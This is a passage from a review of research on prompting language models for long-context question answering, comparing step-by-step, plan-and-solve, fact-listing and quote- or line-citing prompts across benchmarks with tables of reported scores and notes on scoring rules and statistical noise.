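
Requiring an exact match with the reference answer would be a poor remedy, because it fails any correct answer given inside a sentence. *ConvMem* (2026) defends substring match for this reason, citing a model that answered "Kelly Osbourne" when the reference was "Kelly Lee Osbourne". But that answer should also fail a plain substring match, since neither name contains the other. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) describes errors in both directions. An output that contains the reference answer can pass even if it denies that answer,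 while "September 8, 2010" fails against a reference of "8 September 2010".

A better remedy is to apply the rule only to the final answer. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) tests this with a small Llama model on 300 short factual questions. Substring matching on the final answers gave 42.0%, while a language model judging their meaning gave 44.0%. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark of long inputs, makes the final answer easy to isolate by having the model write it after a fixed marker, so a program can discard everything before it.

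### Seven tasks at up to 128,000 tokens

Zhuang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each answer against the question and the reference answers, instead of using substring match. Such judges also make mistakes, and *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* found that GPT-3.5 made some that no person would. Newer judges seem more dependable. In *MemLens* (2026), a test of memory over long conversations with images, two different judge models agreed with a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

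The model was again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tested on seven tasks from HELMET at five input lengths. HotpotQA supplied the multi-hop questions. The questions in Natural Questions (real search queries), TriviaQA and PopQA are mostly about a single fact. The other three tasks use long narratives. NarrativeQA covers books and film scripts, and two sets from InfiniteBench, one of them multiple-choice, cover novels. Zhuang and colleagues used the prompts as baselines for a model they had trained themselves, so they had little reason to tune the prompts.

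Their appendix gives the score for each task and length. The averages over the seven tasks are:

| Prompt | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 45.7 | 48.2 | 51.6 | 53.6 | 53.4 |
| Step-by-step | 47.4 | 51.0 | 53.4 | 56.1 | 49.1 |
| Fact-and-reflection | 47.4 | 49.9 | 54.6 | 56.5 | 53.9 |
| Plan-and-solve | 49.4 | 50.9 | 57.9 | 57.7 | 55.1 |

Plan-and-solve scored highest at every length except 16,000 tokens, where the step-by-step prompt scored 0.1 points higher. Plan-and-solve gained 1.7 to 6.2 points over the default prompt, far less than the 12 to 14 points in the other study. Fact-and-reflection gained 0.5 to 3 points. The step-by-step prompt gained a little up to 64,000 tokens but lost 4.3 points at 128,000.

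The averages hide large differences between tasks, as the scores at 128,000 tokens show.

| Task | Default | Step-by-step | Fact-and-reflection | Plan-and-solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.0 | 56.7 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| Natural Questions | 56.1 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 80.6 | 57.2 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| PopQA | 56.1 | 60.6 | 65.0 | 61.1 |
| NarrativeQA | 38.0 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 39.0 |
| InfiniteBench QA | 48.0 | 43.0 | 37.0 | 40.0 |
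| InfiniteBench multiple-choice | 55.0 | 44.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

All three prompts raised scores on HotpotQA but lowered them on Natural Questions. There, step-by-step and fact-and-reflection scored below the default prompt at all five input lengths, by up to 18.3 and 16.1 points respectively. Plan-and-solve lost less, and it scored slightly above the default at 16,000 tokens. The lack of a gain makes sense when one passage can answer the question, because there is nothing to combine, but it is less clear why the prompts lowered scores so much.

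On TriviaQA, the step-by-step prompt's score fell from 82.2% at 64,000 tokens to 57.2% at 128,000, while no other prompt's score changed by more than 2.3 points. This drop accounts for about three quarters of the step-by-step prompt's deficit in the average at 128,000 tokens. The prompt may have genuinely failed at that length, or something may have gone wrong in a single run.

The multiple-choice task distorts the averages at shorter lengths. Half the novels in this set run to more than 167,000 tokens, so a novel cut to 8,000 tokens will usually lack the evidence needed to answer. At that length, the default prompt scored 9% and plan-and-solve scored 27%. Blind guessing among four options would score 25%, so with the default prompt the model was presumably often refusing to choose. At 32,000 tokens, plan-and-solve scored 48% and the default prompt 24%. This task accounts for 3.4 points of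 plan-and-solve's 6.2-point average gain at that length, and some of that may come from the model guessing more often.

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that structured prompts such as plan-and-solve help with shorter inputs but struggle at 128,000 tokens. Their results only partly support this. On HotpotQA, plan-and-solve's accuracy fell from 71.1% at 8,000 tokens to 50.0% at 128,000, but the default prompt's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 40.0%, so plan-and-solve's lead grew from 7.8 points to 10. The conclusion fits the step-by-step average much better than it fits plan-and-solve.

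All these figures are noisier than the number of test items suggests, because HELMET repeats questions. It uses each HotpotQA question three times with the passages in different orders, and each question from the other three fact-finding sets six times with the answer in different places. The HotpotQA scores are all consistent with 90 test items, and the scores on the other three sets with 180, which would mean 30 distinct questions in each set. Answers to copies of the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If they always were, each group of copies would count as a single observation in Miller's formula. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error.

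A HotpotQA score of 50% has a standard error of 5.3 points if the 90 items are independent, or 9.1 points if there are only 30 independent items. Wang's rule gives a standard error of 1.7 to 2.7 points for a difference between two seven-task averages. Chance could easily produce plan-and-solve's gain at 128,000 tokens, but not its gain at 32,000 tokens.

### HotpotQA in both studies

HotpotQA offers a direct check, because both studies ran it on the same 8B model at similar lengths.

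| Prompt | Li, Yang and colleagues (average 12,779 tokens) | Zhuang and colleagues (8,000 tokens) | Zhuang and colleagues (16,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 55.5 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| Step-by-step | 62.5 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| Fact-and-reflection | 67.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Plan-and-solve | 64.0 | 71.1 | 66.7 |

Plan-and-solve gained 8.5 points when scored by substring match, and 7.8 and 10 points when judged by GPT-4o. This is the best evidence that its gain on multi-hop questions isn't caused by the scoring rule.

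Fact-and-reflection was the best of the three prompts under substring match, with a gain of 11.5 points, but the worst under the judge, where it lost 4.4 points at 8,000 tokens and gained 2.2 at 16,000. We would expect this if substring match had been giving credit for answers that appeared in the list of facts but that the model didn't choose. With so few questions, the change could also be due to chance. The prompts may also have differed. Zhuang and colleagues don't print the wording of theirs, and they describe fact-and-reflection as a method that "iteratively verifies and refines factual claims", which is a poor description of the single-response prompt that Li, Yang and colleagues used.

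Averaged over all five lengths, plan-and-solve scored 10.7 points higher than the default prompt on HotpotQA, step-by-step scored 6.0 points higher and fact-and-reflection 4.2 points higher. The gains didn't shrink as the input grew, so these prompts are likely to help this model with multi-hop questions even at 128,000 tokens. Plan-and-solve is the sensible one to try first because it had the highest average in both studies, though neither study shows that it is really better than plain step-by-step reasoning.

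### The missing test on newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the three-way comparison on long inputs since Zhuang and colleagues revised their paper in May 2025, so there are apparently no such results for the models of 2025 and 2026. *LongBench Pro* comes closest. It has two prompts for each question, which differ only in whether the model must answer directly or think step by step first. Neither requires a plan or a list of facts.

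*Evaluating Prompt Engineering Techniques for RAG in Small Language Models* (2026) covers more kinds of prompt. Some of its templates tell the model to extract key facts before reasoning, and others tell it to split the question into sub-questions. But these prompts are for small models that read documents already selected by a search system, which removes most of the difficulty of a long input.

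Researchers who still use the older models have mostly kept the simplest prompt or something close to it. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) includes "Let's think step by step" in its LongBench v2 prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but gives no reasoning instruction to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers.

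## When step-by-step reasoning helps: input length, task and model

The step-by-step prompt is the only one of the three prompts that researchers have tested across many models, tasks and input lengths. Their results conflict on whether it helps more as the input grows. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Matters*, found that the gain increases with input length. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, found that it stays roughly constant in most models. Zhuang and colleagues found a small average gain that turned into a loss at 128,000 tokens.

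Input length alone is a poor predictor of how much a step-by-step prompt helps. Longer inputs cause more errors for the prompt to correct, but a growing share of those errors are failures to find the evidence, which the prompt is bad at correcting. The task and the model's training are better predictors.

### Evidence that the gain grows with length

Zhu and colleagues gave seven models 449 multiple-choice questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The inputs ran from 10,000 to 128,000 tokens. LongBench v2 supplied 257 questions about real documents. The other 192 were synthetic. Half required finding a single hidden fact (a RULER task), and half required combining three scattered facts (a BABILong task). The table gives the gain from step-by-step reasoning, in points, for the five larger models.

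| Model | Under 32,000 tokens (199 items) | 32,000 to 96,000 (161 items) | Over 96,000 (89 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.0 | +1.3 | +6.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +3.5 | +9.3 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +2.0 | +9.9 | +9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +1.0 | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| GPT-4o | −0.5 | +5.5 | +5.7 |
| Average | +2.0 | +6.2 | +5.8 |

The two smallest models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, improved on some tasks but not others. On single-fact retrieval, the prompt didn't raise scores and sometimes lowered them, since most of the models already scored close to 100%.

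The growth in the averages is weak evidence. If accuracy was around 60%, Wang's rule from the previous section gives a standard error of 5.2 points for one model's gain on 89 questions. Averaging over five models reduces this to 2.3 points at best, because all five answered the same questions and their errors may be correlated. The longest group's lead over the shortest is then about 1.4 standard errors. Pooling the two longer groups raises the lead to just under 2 standard errors, so the growth could be real or due to chance.

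The groups also contain different questions, so a change in the mix of tasks could look like an effect of length. The longest group consists of the 48 synthetic items at 128,000 tokens and only 41 questions about real documents.

*LongBench v2* (2024) provides a check because it reports scores with and without step-by-step reasoning for all 503 questions, and its 17 models include the same five. The table shows average gains in points, calculated from these scores, and uses the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

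| Models | Under 32,000 words | 32,000 to 128,000 | Over 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open models | +3.7 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| The five larger models of Zhu and colleagues | +4.2 | +1.2 | +3.7 |

The gain didn't grow in either row. These lengths are in words, so nearly all the questions that Zhu and colleagues used would fall into the first two groups. The gain for their five models went down from the first group to the second.

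Much of that dip comes from one model. Qwen2.5-72B lost 5.2 points in the middle group when run without YaRN, a method for adapting a model to inputs longer than those it was trained on, but gained 2.8 points with it. Using the YaRN scores changes the second row to 3.7, 2.8 and 3.2, which is flat. This small but direct test indicates that a model badly set up for long inputs can lose points from a prompt that would otherwise help it.

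*LongBench v2* warns that its tasks also differ between length groups. To isolate the effect of length, an experiment has to keep the question fixed and add filler.

### The same questions with more filler

Levy and colleagues did this with 300 true-or-false questions, each of which depends on two short paragraphs. In one task, one paragraph says that Julie is younger than Julian, the other says that Samantha is younger than Julie, and the question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian. The researchers then added filler to lengthen the text from about 250 tokens to 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. They varied the filler and the positions of the two paragraphs within it.

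Average accuracy across five models fell from 92% to 68%. The best of the five was a late-2023 version of GPT-4. These inputs are very short by current standards, and current models would no doubt do far better, so the experiment is now useful for its design and the kinds of error it revealed.

The step-by-step prompt used a longer wording that began "Let's work this out in a step by step way". In most models, it raised accuracy by roughly the same amount at every input length, so it did little to reduce the drop in accuracy on longer inputs. The exceptions were GPT-4, which gained more on longer inputs, and Gemini Pro, which gained on the shortest inputs but lost accuracy on longer ones.

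Levy and colleagues also looked at how the responses went wrong, and four problems became more common with length:

- Models gave no answer, often saying that the text did not contain enough information.
- Some drifted towards answering "false", although half the correct answers were "true".
- Under the step-by-step prompt, some gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards.
- The written reasoning left out one or both of the relevant facts.

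The last two directly undermine the prompt. Reasoning written after the answer can't influence it, as Wei and colleagues had shown with short problems. The odds of a wrong answer were 3.6 times as high when the answer came first, and 3.1 times as high when the reasoning omitted a relevant fact. These are correlations, and a hard question might cause both the omission and the error. Still, we would expect these omissions if the model never found the passage. Long inputs may also make models reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models write shorter reasoning when context is added.

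Longer inputs can lower accuracy even when the model doesn't have to search for the relevant passage. In one version of the test, the filler consisted only of copies of the two key paragraphs, and accuracy still fell with length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) comes to the same conclusion.

### Why the gain can rise, stay flat or fall

GPT-4 was unusual in that it answered 98% to 100% of the questions correctly on the shortest inputs without reasoning, so prompting it to reason could barely improve its accuracy. The gain could grow only once longer inputs caused some errors.

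A little arithmetic makes this general. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model gets right when it answers directly. Let *r* be the share of its wrong answers that reasoning corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that reasoning spoils. Then

gain = (1 − *a*) · *r* − *a* · *s*

If a model gets 98% right on a short input, reasoning can add at most 2 points, and spoiling a few right answers would turn that gain into a loss. On a longer input, with *a* = 0.6, *r* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.05, the gain is 9 points. On a very long one, with *a* = 0.3, *r* = 0.1 and the same *s*, it drops to 5.5 points, because there are many more errors but reasoning corrects few of them.

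The results in *NOLIMA* (2025) follow this pattern. NoLiMa is a test in which the question shares almost no words with the sentence that answers it. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to make the connection itself. Some questions require a second association, such as from Dresden to the state that contains it. In this test, "two-hop" means two associations, and the answer is still in a single sentence.

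The researchers tested 58 combinations of question and sentence, inserting each sentence at 26 positions in texts of various lengths. They ran 7,540 trials per length, comparing step-by-step and direct answers from Llama-3.3-70B. The last row in each half of the table shows the gain from step-by-step reasoning divided by the error rate of direct answers.

| | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
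|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One association** | | | | |
| Direct | 90.3% | 84.1% | 73.2% | 56.2% |
| Step-by-step | 95.6% | 91.1% | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| Gain in points | 5.3 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Errors removed (net) | 55% | 44% | 35% | 10% |
| **Two associations** | | | | |
| Direct | 70.7% | 57.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Step-by-step | 82.4% | 70.1% | 56.7% | 34.3% |
| Gain in points | 11.7 | 12.7 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
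| Errors removed (net) | 40% | 30% | 24% | 11% |

In this experiment, whether the benefit grows, peaks or shrinks with input length depends on the measure. In points, the gain rises up to 16,000 tokens and then falls. *NOLIMA* itself reports the gain as a percentage of the direct score, and for two associations that figure nearly doubles, from 16.5% at 4,000 tokens to 32.4% at 32,000, mostly because the direct score falls sharply. The net share of errors that the prompt removes shrinks with each increase in length.

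The gain from reasoning peaks more sharply on the ten hardest questions. On texts of up to 1,000 tokens, the model scored 98.3% when answering directly and 97.1% with reasoning. Reasoning added between 14 and 17.5 points on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but only 1.2 points at 32,000, where the model scored around 10% with either prompt.

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the gain from reasoning both rose and fell within one counting task. They scattered up to 20 records through a long text and asked models how many there were. The models either answered immediately or used thinking mode, in which they reason at length first. Thinking mode is trained rather than prompted, but the experiment gives the cleanest recent data on input length. The table shows accuracy with five records for the four models whose differences are most instructive.

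| Model | 1,000 tokens: direct | Thinking | Gain | 20,000 tokens: direct | Thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36.7% | 100% | 63.3 | 33.3% | 43.3% | 10.0 |
| Nemotron-v2-9B | 40.0% | 100% | 60.0 | 3.3% | 33.3% | 30.0 |
| Nemotron-3-4B | 46.7% | 96.7% | 50.0 | 13.3% | 73.3% | 60.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73.3% | 96.7% | 23.3 | 16.7% | 70.0% | 53.3 |

Each figure comes from only 30 texts, but the contrast is far too large to be noise. Ministral had the highest direct score, so it had the least to gain at 1,000 tokens. Gemma lost most of its benefit at 20,000 tokens because its thinking mode had begun to fail. Over the full range of counts and lengths, thinking added between 28 and 63 points in the 12 pairs tested.

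Shan and colleagues also looked inside two of the models to see why reasoning helps here. When the model answers at once, it spreads its attention over all the records. Switching off the components responsible for this changed the count by 54.5% in Qwen3-8B and 24.7% in Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 4% and 6% for random components in the same layers. When the model reasons, it lists the records and attends mainly to one at a time. Its internal state then tracks its place in the list much more clearly. In Qwen3-8B, a simple classifier could identify the number of the current record from that state 98% of the time, compared with 46% without thinking. Key parts of this process also appeared when the researchers turned thinking off and told the model to list the records, which suggests that a prompt can produce the same effect.

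The account also explains why reasoning still becomes less accurate as the input gets longer. If the model fails to retrieve a record with probability γ at each step, and needs *N* records, its accuracy is about (1 − γ)<sup>*N*</sup>. With a failure rate of 2%, it gets 96% of two-record questions right and 82% of ten-record questions. With a failure rate of 10%, the figures are 81% and 35%. A longer input raises γ, and the loss compounds with each additional step. Writing more doesn't fix this. On the difficult tracking tasks in *LEAPS* (2026), scores stopped improving once models had more than 16,000 tokens for reasoning.

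### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

Most of these studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so tasks can be compared with the model held roughly constant. Step-by-step prompting raised its average score by 12 points over the default prompt on the multi-hop questions of Li, Yang and colleagues. It raised the score by 0.4 points on LongBench v2 and lowered it by 1 point on the varied tasks of *LongBench Pro*. Input length also differs, but it can't be the main reason for the different results, because Zhuang and colleagues measured a gain of almost 17 points on HotpotQA at 128,000 tokens.

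Step-by-step prompts suit multi-hop questions because each written step identifies what the model should look for next. Single-fact questions don't benefit in this way, and reasoning may make retrieval less reliable. *RecaLLM* (2026) tests one way this could happen. The model has to find the value that matches a key in a long list. In one condition the prompt names the key, and in the other the model must first solve a mathematics problem whose answer is the key. The models usually solved the problem, but they then retrieved the value much less reliably than when the prompt named the key. The paper calls this being "lost in thought" and reports it at every length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

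That is a plausible but unproven reason for the losses on Natural Questions in the previous section. The models in *RecaLLM* were reasoning about mathematics, which a question like "What did the new bridge cost?" doesn't require. The experiment does show that reasoning before a search can make the search worse.

Results on real documents are less consistent. For *LooGLE v2*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,934 questions on legal cases, company reports, game records and software, with texts from 16,000 to 2 million tokens. They tested step-by-step reasoning on four small models. The table shows the change in points.

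| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | GLM-4-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law: missing articles | +10.9 | +10.2 | −1.8 | −3.6 |
| Law: relevant cases | +4.6 | +19.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Finance: calculating a metric | +4.7 | −2.0 | +20.7 | +4.0 |
| Finance: trends | +3.0 | +2.0 | −13.0 | +4.3 |
| Finance: comparing companies | +8.0 | −0.6 | +2.7 | +2.3 |
| Games: environment | +3.4 | −10.3 | +0.6 | −4.7 |
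| Games: player behaviour | +13.2 | −13.0 | +2.6 | −2.4 |
| Games: rules | +8.7 | −7.9 | +1.0 | −3.4 |
| Code: chains of function calls | −5.5 | −1.6 | −0.1 | −13.0 |
| Code: changes between versions | −2.2 | −6.2 | −1.1 | −1.5 |

He and colleagues conclude that the prompt doesn't consistently improve overall performance but helps with structured tasks such as finance. Finance results improved in nine of twelve cases, and the average gain was 3 points. GLM's 20.7-point gain on one task accounts for more than half of the total gain, and the same model lost 13 points on another. He and colleagues also say Qwen gained notably, but its overall average was 28.9% both with and without reasoning.

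The code results are more consistent, and they are all losses. The reason isn't obvious, since following a chain of function calls seems ideal for step-by-step reasoning. These models scored below 30% on the task to begin with, so they may have been unable to find the right functions at all. The texts also averaged about 250,000 tokens, while three of the four models accept 128,000 or fewer. The testers cut the middle out of texts that were too long, which may have removed evidence the models needed.

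Step-by-step prompting can also lower scores on medical text. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) compares step-by-step and direct answers to the same questions and finds that the relative loss from reasoning grew with the length of the reasoning. Part of this increase arises because direct scores were also lower on the questions that drew long reasoning, so the same absolute loss was a larger share of the score. The comparison also doesn't show whether long reasoning causes errors or hard questions cause both long reasoning and errors.

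### Model size and training

Zhu and colleagues suggest that small models gain less because they can't reason well enough. The results in *LongBench v2* seem at first to fit this explanation. On average, its three open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained 1.3 points, and the seven larger ones gained 4.4.

*LongBench Pro* covers more models, including newer ones, and model size explains much less in its results. It contains 1,500 questions in English and Chinese, with inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. Models without a thinking mode received both the direct and the step-by-step prompt.

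| Model | Direct | Step-by-step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 | 52.5 | 63.8 | +11.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct-2507 | 43.8 | 54.5 | +10.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 36.8 | 45.7 | +8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 51.7 | 56.7 | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.7 | 49.4 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 40.1 | 40.7 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.2 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.1 | 20.1 | −1.0 |

With a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained 8.9 points, while a Llama model a hundred times its size gained almost nothing. Gains varied somewhat with size within each model family, but much more between families. *LongBench Pro* attributes the difference between families to training, arguing that a model that has learned to use written reasoning benefits from a prompt that asks for it. That seems right, but nobody has tested it by training the same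 model in two ways and comparing the gains on this benchmark.

Different output limits may account for part of the gap but are unlikely to account for all of it. The testers let models with a 256,000-token window write up to 32,000 tokens when reasoning, and limited the others to 8,000. The three Qwen models had the higher limit, and Llama and Gemma had the lower one. But DeepSeek-V3 gained 5 points with the lower limit, which is within the range of 4.4 to 6.7 points that the Ministral 3 models gained with the higher one.

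An average gain near zero can also mask larger changes. Llama-3.1-405B gained 5.9 points on the questions that *LongBench Pro* labels easy and lost 3.6 on those it labels extreme. Qwen3-235B gained 21.2 points on the easy questions and 1.2 on the extreme ones. The labels exaggerate this contrast somewhat, because the testers based them on which questions a group of models, including Llama-3.1-405B, had answered correctly. If those answers came from the step-by-step prompt, a question on which reasoning happened to succeed was more likely to be labeled easy.

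Training also mattered in the older experiments of Baker and colleagues. When they added step-by-step reasoning to their 20-document test, GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-7B, both trained to follow instructions, did better in most conditions, while a version of Llama 2 without that training did much worse. Their reasoning prompt included worked examples and their baseline did not, so some of the gain may have come from the examples. The Llama model seems to have relied on the examples instead of the documents. Even where reasoning helped, the models still did better when the pieces of evidence were close together.

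### The baseline and the form of the answer

Most of the gains in this section are measured against a direct-answer prompt. Levy and colleagues told the models to "Answer only True or False", and *LongBench v2* allowed 128 tokens for a direct reply. Li, Yang and colleagues found that this kind of baseline can inflate a gain by up to 11 points. Zhuang and colleagues found smaller gains, perhaps partly because they used the default prompt as their baseline. No one appears to have run both baselines over a range of input lengths.

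*NOLIMA* also tests a multiple-choice format, which adds four names to the question, one of them correct. This raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on two-association questions at 32,000 tokens from 25.9% to 87.2%, while step-by-step reasoning had added 8.4 points. The model could find the sentence and make the connection once it had the name to search for, so the search had been the main obstacle.

This affects how to read the results of Zhu and colleagues, who turned every task into multiple choice. For the synthetic tasks, they took the wrong options from the answers to other questions. In the single-fact task, the right option was therefore probably the only one in the text, and a model could answer by finding which option appeared there. The lack of a gain on that task is weak evidence about open questions such as "What did the new bridge cost?" The losses on Natural Questions are better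 evidence for those.

Reasoning can also raise a score just by making a model give a valid answer. This can explain much of an individual model's gain, but it explains little of the average gain. Mistral-Large-2407 failed to choose a valid option in 16.9% of its direct replies on LongBench v2, but in only 3.6% with reasoning. *LongBench v2* includes a second set of scores that treats invalid replies as random guesses, which reduces the model's gain from 7 points to 3.6. The average gain for the ten open models shrinks only from 3.4 points to 2.9, and it stays nearly flat across the length groups, at 2.7, 2.9 and 3.3.

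The test procedure may also have made the gains look too small. *LongBench v2* used two calls to the model for step-by-step answers, and He and colleagues copied the method. In the first call, the model read the text and wrote up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. In the second, it saw the question and its reasoning, but the text was replaced with a note that it was "too long and omitted here". The model therefore could not go back to the text for facts it had left out of its reasoning.

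## Listing the relevant facts before answering

In one-pass extraction, a model lists the evidence and then answers in the same response. The full text stays in its input, so it can still use facts it left off the list. The fact-and-reflection prompt works this way, and its effect on scores ranged from a clear gain on HotpotQA to a clear loss on Natural Questions. With other prompts, the model lists exact quotes or passage numbers instead of facts in its own words.

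Listing the relevant facts first helps most when a model can find the evidence but has trouble using it. It helps much less when the initial search misses a relevant fact, and models often miss facts that seem irrelevant until they have worked out another fact.

### Quotes, paraphrases and passage numbers

For the question about the engineer's birthplace, the model has to find the passages containing the appointment and the mayor's speech, write down something to represent each one, and then answer.

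| Form | Example | What string matching can check |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim quote | "Ms Ostrow, who was born in Cork" | Whether these words occur in the minutes |
| Paraphrased fact | The engineer comes from Cork | Almost nothing |
| Passage number | Page 41 | Whether page 41 exists and, in a test set with labelled evidence, whether it is the right page |

String matching can't show that a passage supports the answer or that the list is complete. Paraphrases are the hardest to check because a person or another model has to compare their meaning with the source.

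Asking for passage numbers also tests why listing helps. A number contains none of the passage's evidence, so asking for numbers shouldn't help if listing works only by copying evidence to the end of the input.

### Quote-first prompting since 2023

Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) describes an early test of quoting. The testers had Claude write multiple-choice questions about each section of a government publication newer than the model's training data. They then shuffled sections together into documents of about 70,000 and 95,000 tokens. They kept only the questions that a small model, Claude Instant 1.2, could answer from the right section alone.

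One experiment compared four prompts, one without worked examples and three with different sets of them, each with and without an instruction to copy relevant quotes into a "scratchpad" first. Quoting helped in every direct comparison. Combining the scratchpad with examples could lower accuracy when the answer was at the very end of the document, perhaps because the examples pushed the answer further from the question. The larger model, Claude 2, rose from 93.9% to 96.1% accuracy, a 36% reduction in errors, but its prompt combined quotes with examples, so the gain can't be attributed to quoting alone.

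In December 2023, Anthropic raised Claude 2.1's score on a retrieval test from 27% to 98% by starting the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" (Willison, 2023). The test asked about a sentence recommending eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, which had been planted among unrelated essays about startups.

This is weak evidence that quoting helps a model find things, because the added sentence seems mainly to have overcome a reluctance to answer. According to AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"*, Anthropic said it had trained the model not to answer when a document gave too little support, and that sentences that belonged in the text didn't cause the same problem.

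Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still advises asking the model for relevant quotes first when a task involves long documents, but gives no figures to support this. In its sample prompt, the model copies quotes from a patient's records and then uses them to list information that would help a doctor with the diagnosis. Since Claude 4.6, developers can no longer write the start of the model's reply, so they would have to put the Claude 2.1 sentence in the instructions. The Decoder suggested the same workaround for chatbot users in 2023.

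### Asking for the page or line

*Can't Remember Details in Long Documents?* (Agrawal, Gao and Gajek, 2024) introduced R&R, short for reprompting and in-context retrieval. Reprompting repeats the question and instructions every 10,000 tokens within the document. In-context retrieval is a form of two-pass extraction in which the model lists up to five relevant "pages" (numbered passages of about a paragraph) in one call and answers from those pages alone in a second.

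The best evidence on one-pass extraction comes from a side test with GPT-4 Turbo at 40,000 tokens. The SQuAD questions are about single Wikipedia paragraphs, and the PubMed questions are about medical abstracts from 2024.

| Request | SQuAD | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.6% | 68.4% |
| Answer and page number | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| Page number only (correct page) | 87.6% | 94.8% |

Asking for a page number as well as an answer improved the answers by 16.4 and 13.6 points. Each score covers 50 questions, with the answer placed at five different positions. Even counting each question only once, both gains are a little over two standard errors by Wang's rule. GPT-4 Turbo could name the right page far more often than it could answer directly, so an explicit search could help substantially.

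The main experiment used documents of up to 80,000 tokens, and the scores in this table are for that maximum length. The baseline already included a request for the page number, so the gains are improvements over one-pass extraction.

| Test set | Baseline | Reminders only | Retrieval only | Both (R&R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48.9 | 58.0 | 57.6 | 63.8 |
| SQuAD | 72.0 | 70.4 | 88.7 | 90.9 |
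| HotpotQA | 50.4 | 54.8 | 56.4 | 61.6 |
| PubMed | 66.0 | 77.1 | 89.8 | 95.1 |
| **GPT-4 Turbo average** | 59.3 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 77.9 |
| **Claude 2.1 average** | 55.3 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

Retrieval helped GPT-4 Turbo least on HotpotQA, the only multi-hop dataset. The reminders probably worked better in these tests than they would on real documents, because the researchers placed both the evidence and the reminders at 10,000-token intervals, so there was always a reminder near the evidence. *EASE-TTT* (2026) still uses R&R as a baseline, with the same settings.

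Newer models can benefit from citing too. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) numbered every line of the input and asked models to give the supporting line numbers before the answer. They used NoLiMa questions, such as which character can't eat brandade, a fish dish, when the text says only that Stuart is vegan. Citing added 9 to 19 points over asking for the answer alone for Claude Sonnet and Gemini models on inputs of 300,000 to 900,000 characters (roughly 75,000 to 225,000 tokens). GLM-5.2 gained up to 16 points, and GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing. On an easier test with artificial facts, most scores were near 100% with both prompts.

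The samples are small, with 16 combinations of sentence and position at each length and two questions for each combination, so a gain of 9 to 19 points is 3 to 6 extra correct answers out of 32. The citing prompt also restricted the model to the text and let it reply that the question had no answer. Still, gains recurred across lengths and models. The response contained only line numbers, so these gains, like those of Agrawal and colleagues, can't come from copying evidence, and the search itself seems to help.

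### Altered quotes and quotes that fall short

When a list does contain text, the text may be wrong, like the invented fact about the Siri Remote. Li, Verga and colleagues found in 2024 that simply prompting models for supporting evidence often produced severe hallucinations, which misled the models' reasoning.

A quote can also mislead by stopping too early. *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one book has 92 pages and another is 40 pages shorter. The model's quote stopped before the comparison, so the shorter book appeared to be 40 pages long, and the model answered 40 instead of 52. The model added only a full stop to the source's words, so a substring check that ignores punctuation would accept the quote.

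Current models can usually copy text accurately, but they often copy too little to support their claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models 222 clinical questions and told them to back each claim with an exact quote from medical guidelines. A program searched for each quote in the cited section, allowing for an ellipsis and small formatting differences. A language model then judged whether the quotes supported every detail of the claim. The table shows six of the models.

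| Model | Quotes that were verbatim | Claims fully supported by verbatim quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 33.1% |
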